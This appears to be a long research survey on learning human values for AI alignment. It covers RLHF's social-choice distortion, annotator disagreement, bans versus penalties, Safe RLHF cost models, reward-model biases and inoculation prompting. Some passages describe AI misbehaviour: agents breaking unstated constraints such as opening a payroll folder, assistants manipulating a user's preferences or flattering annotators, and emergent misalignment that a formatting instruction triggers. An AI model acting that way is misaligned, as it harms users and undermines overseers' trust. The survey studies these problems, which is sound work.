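Suppose β is 5 and 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special answer. The majority's preference is weak, so it votes against the special answer only 62 percent of the time. The special answer therefore gets half of the votes against any other answer. The ordinary answers also split evenly with one another, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others.

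When choices contain no noise, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers, a result that goes back to Boutilier and colleagues (2012). The limits in the table don't grow with that number, because noisy choices give some information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. RLHF loses this protection when training must also keep the model close to its starting point. Its worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, it has no limit that depends on β alone. For the exponential growth to occur, how often answers appear in the comparisons must differ greatly from how often the starting model produces them. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the frequencies match.

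Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time, so it doesn't need to fit a single reward to everyone's choices.

### Knowing which judgments came from the same person

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer would need to serve the average person. They divide the population into types, each with its own rewards. No method can always learn from anonymous comparisons how the answers rank by average reward if there are at least two answers and two types, and choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards.

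Suppose half of a population prefers A to B by 3 points and the other half prefers B by 1. A's average lead is 1 point, and under the Bradley–Terry model it gets 61 percent of the votes. A would also get 61 percent if 70 percent of people preferred it by 1.9 points and the rest preferred B by 8, but then B would be better on average by about 1 point. We can't tell these two populations apart by collecting more anonymous votes.

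Even a little information about annotators helps. If the data show which pairs of judgments came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for it. If every type judges every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly by using only the unanimous verdicts. For each type, the odds of choosing A are exp(gap), so the odds of a unanimous verdict for A rather than B are the product of these. In the first population, that is

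exp(3) × exp(−1) = exp(2)

Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives the correct average gap of 1. But the two types agree on only 29 percent of such comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss function that trains the language model directly on such data can recover the average only by discarding every disagreement. Fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the results avoids this waste but takes more resources.

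They tested unanimous verdicts with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average 93.9 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent for standard training. The types were known in the simulation, but developers would have to identify them among real annotators.

### Why annotators disagree

A developer needs to know whether a disagreement reflects different values, an unclear task or a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for causes in two datasets where several annotators compared each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, after the researchers excluded cases with only ties and slight preferences. In a sample of these disagreements, each of which could have several causes, answer length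 was a factor in 38 percent for MultiPref and 44 percent for HelpSteer2, an unclear prompt in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the answers in 14 and 24 percent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences rather than annotation errors. But they inferred the causes by reading the prompts and answers, which can't show whether an annotator would make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they preferred the same answer again in 17 of 29 cases, little better than chance.

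Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some judgments express no preference. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, on three occasions. The scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57 percent of these cases to the lack of any real preference and 32 percent to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages cover only contradictory ratings, so they don't refute Zhang and colleagues. People who have no opinion about greetings may still have firm preferences about length.

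A consistent annotator may also be answering a different question from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because both people will give the same answers again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies another ambiguity, which arises when annotators are forced to choose. An even split may come from two groups with opposite preferences or from people who have no preference. Letting annotators record a tie would help separate these cases.

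### What a majority label removes

Developers often collect several judgments of a pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. If three of five annotators choose A, the label is A. It would also be A if all five agreed, or if the two dissenters had misread the prompt. A learner can't infer from the label whether anyone disagreed, or why.

Majority labels also change the voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that training on them ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example with four answers, if group 1 grows to 51 percent of the population and everyone judges every pair, the majority labels reproduce group 1's ranking exactly, and the other 49 percent have no effect on it. In practice, only a few annotators judge each pair, so chance also affects which group has the majority. *Hidden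 Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups.

Keeping every vote does not fully solve the problem if the reward model still gives each answer a single number. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two answers' rewards identified the pairs that annotators disagreed about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every vote. The gap was about as large when people disagreed as when they agreed.

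The same loss of information affects evaluation. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied models that detect sexism in Arabic comments and found that they erred disproportionately on comments that had divided the three annotators. When a model agreed with the one dissenting annotator, the evaluation counted its answer as an error.

### Four responses and their problems

One response is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, then judged answers by the low end of their distributions. Their best version ranked the harmful answer higher for 13.4 percent of jailbreaks, down from 25.1 percent for the standard model, while agreement with helpfulness judgments fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. But identifying both the average and the spread requires extra quality labels. The experiments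 in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the labels might reproduce those models' biases. Even a correct distribution doesn't determine which answer to choose. In the example with four answers, A and C are each worth 0 to half the people, so a cautious developer would deliberately pick B again.

A separate model for each group could give group 1 answer A and group 2 answer C, so everyone would get a value of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend this idea to overlapping groups. With enough data, their method achieves the optimal guarantee of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, and the distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favorite. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison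 per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

Someone still has to choose the groups in advance, and if group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single model. Small groups also need more data. For the same accuracy, a group with 1 percent of users needs about ten times as many total comparisons as a group with 10 percent.

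Finding the groups from anonymous comparisons isn't a reliable alternative. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same splits appear if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Only full rankings distinguish the two cases, by showing that the middle answer is always B in the first and always C in the second.

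Personalization goes further by learning a reward for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for instance, tries to infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this assumes people have stable preferences. A system can't usefully personalize its greetings for someone who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

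Developers could also choose a voting rule openly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, although a majority prefers blue to each alternative. The paper favors maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning. This rule would pick blue, but in the example with four answers it allows any mixture of A, B and C, because none of them loses a majority vote to another.

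*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two impossibility theorems from voting theory to RLHF. Arrow's theorem implies that with three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options without regard to the others, and giving no one person complete control. Sen's theorem implies that a rule that accepts all preferences and respects unanimity can't guarantee even two people the final say over one choice each.

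Some rules also reward dishonesty. Suppose group 1 makes up 60 percent of the population. If everyone ranks honestly, a Borda count still picks B, but if group 1 pretends to prefer D to B, its favorite, A, wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as picking one person at random and following their ranking. However, that rule sometimes lets someone with extreme views decide the outcome.

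### What better data can and cannot settle

Better data could explain many disagreements. Asking people the same question twice shows whether their choices are stable, and asking how they understood a prompt shows whether they interpreted it differently. Checking facts can expose mistakes. Recording who made each judgment lets researchers look for groups with different preferences.

But even perfect knowledge of everyone's values wouldn't determine the best policy. In the example with four answers, a single model could toss a coin between A and C, which gives an average value of 0.5 but leaves half the people with nothing each time. It could instead give everyone B, which is worth only 0.1 but gives everyone something. Choosing between these policies means deciding how much the average matters compared with how the worst-off fare. The example also assumes that a favorite answer is worth the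 same to everyone. If it mattered twice as much to group 2, C would have the highest average, but one person's comparisons can't show how much an answer matters to someone else.

Developers must also decide whose judgments to collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't reflect society's preferences. A representative sample would fix that, but someone must first decide whether it should represent users, citizens or the people the answers affect. Shirali and colleagues favor averaging rewards across types of people in proportion to their numbers, but acknowledge that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. They call the choice of how to combine preferences "inherently a social and policy question".

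Decisions that seem technical can also change whose judgment counts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators whose harm ratings were more consistent also gave higher ratings, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer might remove them just to reduce noise, but doing so would also give more influence to people who see more harm.

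## Reasons, values and prohibitions behind a choice

Suppose a developer avoids disagreement between annotators by learning from only one person, who never makes a mistake, notices every difference and has ranked all the answers in the dataset. The developer then knows which of those answers the person prefers but not why, and the reasons matter when a new case comes up.

Two travelers always take the train from Berlin to Vienna instead of flying, one out of concern for the climate and the other out of fear of flying. Their choices are identical, so a reward model would learn the same thing from both. But when each asks an assistant to book the trip for a colleague, the first wants the colleague to take the train too, while the second wouldn't mind a flight. A developer could add comparisons about colleagues to the dataset, but the two travelers would differ again over whether to send a parcel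 by air.

A record of choices in every possible situation would cover all such cases, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that it would take up an enormous amount of space, and that a bare list gives little guidance about situations that aren't on it. Reasons also show what new information would change a person's mind. If a particular train polluted more than the plane, the climate-minded traveler would want to fly, but the nervous one still would not.

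### Menus that change what a choice means

Sometimes the reason for a choice depends on the other options. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her preference between an apple and nothing therefore reverses when a second apple is added. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept. If the acquaintance had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have gone home. You would like tea as much as before, but you would have learned something about your host from the offer of cocaine.

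Both patterns break the usual tests of rational choice, under which adding an option that nobody picks can't reverse the order of the others. Yet both make sense once we know the person's reasons. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

A reward model that scores only outcomes wrongly predicts what the dinner guest will do. Suppose she leaves the last apple nine times in ten. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options, keeps the odds between any two the same whatever else is available. If someone adds an equally good apple, the odds of her taking neither apple, the first or the second become 9 to 1 to 1. The model therefore predicts that she will take an apple only 18 percent of the time, when in fact she would nearly always take one.

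The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, and a reward function can give them different scores. This works only if the developer already knows that being last matters and that, say, the color of the basket doesn't. If every description included the whole menu, no set of choices could be inconsistent, and we could learn nothing from choices on one menu about choices on another. The developer needs to know the guest's reason in order to decide which details to include.

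An AI assistant can face the same problem. A user who would gladly let it book a hotel might close the app if it also offered to book the same hotel with a stolen card.

### The argument against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentism" for a group of views that they say underlie most alignment research. According to these views, people act roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function, rational agents ought to maximize expected utility, and an AI system is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

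The argument begins with the premise that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference only orders two options, so it is what philosophers call a thin concept. Honesty, health and beauty are thick concepts, because they describe something as well as evaluate it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that calling an act "unkind" instead of "bad" gives part of the reason for the judgment. Values also can't always be judged from the text of an answer alone. To judge whether a research paper is novel, a reader has to compare it with what the field already knows, so the same text could be novel one year and derivative the next.

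The next premise is that some values are incommensurable, meaning people have no common scale for weighing them. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say that either is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, which differs from a tie. If the two options were equal, an extra 1,000 euros for staying would make staying the better option. With a gap, the person may still be unable to say that either is better, even though they would rather stay with the money than without it.

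No reward function can reproduce that pattern. If moving has the same reward as staying, and also the same reward as staying with the money, then the money must add no reward. A forced comparison hides the gap, and even a recorded tie could come from someone who found the two countries too complicated to compare. Gaps seem to be common. Li cites two experiments on decisions under uncertainty in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

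Two further premises concern what AI systems ought to do. Utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not whether they are acceptable, so someone can consistently pursue the ruin of a rival. Annotators are also seldom asked what they want for themselves. When Ouyang and colleagues' contractors rated answers as helpful or truthful, they were judging how well each one met a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy having one, but many of them might answer differently if asked to consider the law and authors' rights.

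Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in the system should agree on those norms. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may be trained to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on diagnosis and treatment. An AI trained on the pooled preferences of both groups might fit neither role. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standard of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know the user's values. Such an assistant helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and may refuse to harm other people.

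### Whether a utility function can express every trade-off

Preferentists can reply that any consistent set of trade-offs can be written as a utility function, however many values went into it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can rank any two options (completeness). If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity). Their preferences change smoothly with probabilities (continuity). Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which they prefer (independence). Such a person chooses as if maximizing the average of some utility, which can give weight to honesty, fairness or good manners as easily as to money. An assistant also has to do something, and whatever it does amounts to a trade-off.

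The theorem assumes completeness, which people with preferential gaps lack. Preferentists therefore need an argument that gaps are irrational, and the best known is the money pump. Suppose the person who can't rank the two countries could stay and receive 1,000 euros. They don't prefer this to moving, so they might agree to swap it for the move. They might then agree to swap the move for staying without the money, which would leave them 1,000 euros worse off even though they objected to neither swap.

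Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen to answer this. The person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Once they have turned down staying with the money, they refuse to stay without it. They keep their gap and lose nothing. But whether they accept a swap then depends on what they were offered before, which a utility function defined only on the final outcomes can't express. The rule seems reasonable, so the money pump doesn't show that everyone must fill their gaps.

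Even for someone whose preferences have no gaps, the theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits all of them. A developer sees just a sample of those preferences, and different utility functions can fit the same sample. The two train passengers, for example, have different utility functions that agree on every trip in the data.

The preferentist reply holds for many everyday tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be adequate when people are willing to weigh their values against one another, as they usually are when buying groceries, planning a trip or doing math homework. Their proposal is also less developed than the theory it would replace. It doesn't settle which norms an assistant should follow. Developers would still have to learn those norms from people's judgments, and an annotator's choice of answer A doesn't show which norm the annotator applied.

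### Bans and large penalties

A strict ban is hard to learn from comparisons because a large penalty can lead to the same choices. Suppose an agent could finish its work sooner by opening a payroll folder, and an annotator who never errs compares versions of the work in which the agent opened the folder with versions in which it didn't. The benefit of opening the folder ranges from 1 to 5 points, and the annotator always prefers the version in which it stayed closed. A penalty of 6 explains every choice, and so does an infinite one. If opening the folder would bring a benefit of 12, an agent that has learned a penalty of 6 would open it for a net gain of 6 points, while an agent that has learned a ban would leave it closed.

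If the annotator's choices had no noise, more comparisons with benefits up to 5 would not help, since any penalty above 5 fits them all. With noise, they help a little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator with a penalty of 6 would choose the violation 27 percent of the time when the benefit is 5, which a developer would soon notice. But an annotator with a penalty of 12 would choose it about once in 1,100 comparisons at that benefit, so a few hundred comparisons would look the same as a ban. That annotator would choose the violation half the time if the benefit were 12.

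With an infinite penalty, any chance of a violation, even one in a billion, would outweigh every possible benefit, so an agent that can never be quite certain what a command will do could hardly act. Such a penalty also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, so an ordinary utility function can't represent the ban. People who respect a ban still accept a small risk of breaking it by accident. An accountant who would never read a client's private letters still carries the mail, although an envelope might tear and expose one. It is more natural to treat a ban as a constraint on which actions the agent may choose and to let the agent maximize reward among the permitted actions.

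Large temptations are also rare in the data. Developers usually collect comparisons between a model's own answers. If one answer in 1,000 contains a violation, about 20 of 10,000 comparisons will include one. If only one violation in 100 brings a benefit above 5, the expected number of informative comparisons is 0.2, and there is an 82 percent chance that the dataset contains none. Training makes this worse, because a model that learns to follow the rule produces fewer violations to compare. The cases that would distinguish a ban from a penalty may therefore first arise when the model is in use. Agents in use have already readily broken constraints that were missing from their instructions.

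### Separate labels for harm

Developers can learn more about prohibitions by asking about them separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential example. Its annotators first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the answers twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for instance, an answer that complies may rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

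The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers. Rankings alone would leave the zero point of the cost arbitrary. The labels fix it by treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe:

P(answer is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cost))

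An answer with a cost of 0 is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and one with a cost of 2 has an 88 percent chance of being unsafe. Helpfulness scores could not have supplied this information, because they had no significant correlation with the safety labels in *BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset whose labeling method Dai and colleagues adopted.

Dai and colleagues wanted a model that never gives an answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer, so they limited the average cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this limit an expected safety constraint and distinguishes it from the safety of a single answer. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the tenth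 answer is almost certainly harmful.

To enforce the limit, the training algorithm maximizes

reward − λ × cost

and raises λ when the average cost is too high or lowers it when there is room to spare. With λ at 2, an answer with a cost of 3 gets a penalty of 6, and it still wins if it is 12 points more helpful than a harmless answer with a cost of 0. The annotators' yes-or-no label has become an adjustable penalty again.

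The method nevertheless worked much better than a single ranking. Over three rounds of training, the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that were harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent on the researchers' own test prompts. Part of that drop probably came from new prompts, since from the second round on the researchers attacked the model to find weaknesses the existing prompts missed. But in a comparison limited to the first round, training on one overall preference made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than separate labels did. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the questions were separate, 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent for an overall preference.

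Later methods mostly strengthen enforcement of the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model is writing, without changing its parameters.

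Where these guarantees refer to a learned cost, they are only as good as the labels and the model trained on them. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8 percent of test answers correctly. A developer who wanted a ban could block every answer with a cost above zero, however helpful, but a model with that accuracy would block some harmless answers and let some harmful ones through. The labels also cover only the listed harms. An annotator who checks 14 general categories has no place to record that this user's payroll folder is off limits.

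### Preferences that change

A complete record of one person's preferences can also contain contradictions because the person has changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Both requests are sincere and clear, and the assistant has to decide which one to follow.

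The choice is harder if the assistant can influence Alice. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and feel content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues analyze such cases by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first step scores −100, but the theories turn him into a believer, and he values each later step at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as he has them and doing nothing scores 0, influencing him totals 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

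Counting only a person's initial preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believes the theories when the developer trains the reward model, the system will keep him believing them, even if he later begins to doubt them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing and keep him writing, even though he turns out to hate the life and scores every further step at −10.

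Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Can reward changing the person, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores everything they wanted earlier |
| Those the person has at the start | Can lock them in or make them miserable |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still lead to bad influence |
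| Those at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the system little to do |
| Those for the current step only | Can still favor clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Those of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| Those of every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Often allows only doing nothing |

They suggest that standard RLHF for language models is closest to counting the preferences a person has at the end, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. Flattering or persuading the annotators can therefore raise an answer's score.

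These deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it does. Better data would not remove the problem, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions change them. The scores also don't distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. Bob's scores would still be −100 and 100 if the system had been a good teacher giving him piano lessons that he disliked at first and later loved.

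Some changes in preference are easier to handle because they come from learning more. If Alice gave up fast food after reading about its effects, an assistant could try to serve the preferences she would have if she were well informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It doesn't help when someone's values change without their learning anything new, for instance when they take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive one.

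### What alignment papers assume about values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to find out how alignment researchers treat these questions. Two members of the team assessed each paper using a list of questions. The table shows the main results and how often the assessors agreed before they settled some of their differences by discussion.

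| Finding | Share of papers (%) | Agreement between assessors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79 | 75.1 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90 | 88.8 |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82 | 85.5 |
| Uses utility maximization | 87 | 84.2 |
| Doesn't specify whose values | 91 | 80.1 |
| Treats values as static | 53 | 51.0 |

The figure for static values is the least reliable. Agreement on that question was only slightly better than chance, and the category also included papers that didn't explain how values change. A paper about single conversations might reasonably leave that out.

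The way the papers were selected probably raised some of the other figures. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, including the one by Ouyang and colleagues, and drew their sample from highly cited work that cites them. All four are about training models on human preferences, so it isn't surprising that most of the sample uses preferences and maximizes a reward. The sample ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the more recent work on norms and changing preferences. But neither the selection nor the 2024 cutoff explains why four in five papers about aligning AI with human values don't describe what values are.

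## What a pretrained model's prior knowledge fills in

Developers may not need to define values if language models have already learned about them from human writing. Most of the results so far concern a learner that has only instructions, ratings or rankings. A pretrained model also has prior knowledge from the stories, complaints, laws and apologies in its training text, which show what people care about. It can predict without a labeled example that wedding guests want to arrive before the ceremony.

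Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Without it, a learner needs at least thirty comparisons to answer thirty independent yes-or-no questions about what a user allows. If a model can already predict each answer with 95 percent accuracy, each question leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and all thirty leave about 8.6 bits. In principle, nine or ten well-designed comparisons could then be enough on average.

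### The argument from prior knowledge

The strongest objection to pessimism about these channels has three premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model a good representation of what people want and value, including much that they leave unsaid.
2. A modest number of instructions, ratings or rankings is enough to select that representation from everything else the model has learned.
3. Training on these data makes the model act on that representation, even in new situations.

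If all three are true, the theorems about identifiability still hold but matter much less. The data would still fit many goals, but nobody familiar with people would take most of them seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from behavior alone, and human writing is an obvious place to look for them.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) defends a version of the first premise. The essay responds to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that human values are too complex to specify easily. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother far from the center of a burning building, which the genie could do without keeping her safe. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what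 users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Barnett claimed that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer. This is a stronger claim than saying GPT-4 understands values, because an AI could understand them and still lie or stay silent about them. Barnett expected GPT-4's successors to judge outcomes about as well as an average person. In a review a year later, Barnett added that language models rarely make the mistake described in older thought experiments, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible does so at any cost.

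Barnett's evidence is general experience with GPT-4, not a controlled test, and newer models are far more capable. But in harder tests, models often missed the unstated requirements in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios and broke the unstated constraints in Huang and colleagues' tasks. These failures don't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, since a model that opens a payroll folder might still answer correctly if asked whether the owner would mind.

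### Knowing what people value and acting on it

According to Barnett, the MIRI researchers reply that they never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them. Barnett quotes a MIRI research agenda that compares this to human evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but that doesn't make them object to contraception.

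Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about human values. He argues that MIRI researchers expected two difficulties, specifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and that GPT-4 makes the first look easier. His argument supports the premise about knowledge but doesn't settle the premise about action.

Experiments show that a model's actions can differ greatly from what its knowledge would suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried to prevent this by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of a set of general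 questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) also required answers formatted as Python strings, the figure rose to 22.3 percent.

The model had the same parameters and got the same questions in both tests, so it had not lost its knowledge of what people value. The formatting instruction resembled the coding examples and brought back the behavior the model had learned from them. More training can greatly reduce this behavior. When the researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, misaligned answers fell to 0.41 percent with the formatting instruction, still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

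### The same comparisons on different models

If a modest number of labels were enough to pick out what people want, different models trained on the same labels should produce similar rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using small models that are now obsolete. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, or 25 per size.

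The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on test data that resembled their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been between answers of nearly equal quality. However, the answers that each reward model scored highest also got significantly lower scores from reward models with different pretraining, and reinforcement learning against one reward model increased the disagreement.

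Developers can combine several reward models so that one model's mistake has less influence. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, this worked better when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward, which had to be set to a common standard before the models were combined. Otherwise, a cautious rule that uses the lowest score would almost always ignore a reward model that added 5 to every answer's reward. Combining reward models could not correct mistakes that they all shared, so models trained to summarize accurately still learned to write summaries that were too short, and assistants still overused stock formats.

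Models from different companies can differ in more systematic ways. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The highest-scoring answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

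Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The researchers found the same split between freedom and love in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training.

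A starting model can therefore influence the result through both the reward model and the language model that developers train with that reward model. Suppose "Love" is three times as likely as "Freedom" in one starting model and a third as likely in another. If the same reward multiplies the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" by ten in both, the odds become 30 to 1 in the first model and about 3.3 to 1 in the second.

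One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that would help a model choose between them. Prior knowledge is supposed to fill this kind of gap, but different models fill it differently. A developer who chooses a starting model for its price or speed therefore also chooses some of the values it will express where the comparisons give little guidance.

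### The same answers with different instructions

The same example answers can lead to different behavior even with a single starting model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on them, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish." added to every prompt. When tested without that line, the new model answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the added line was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

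The example answers were the same each time. This method, called inoculation prompting, involves asking for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

The instruction changes what a learner can infer from an answer. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 that an assistant answers in English unless asked for another language, rather than always in Spanish. If the first kind of assistant would give an unrequested Spanish answer only 1 percent of the time, one such answer brings the odds to about even, and a second makes "always in Spanish" about 100 times as likely as the alternative. But if the user asks for Spanish, both kinds of assistant would answer in Spanish, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many examples the learner sees.

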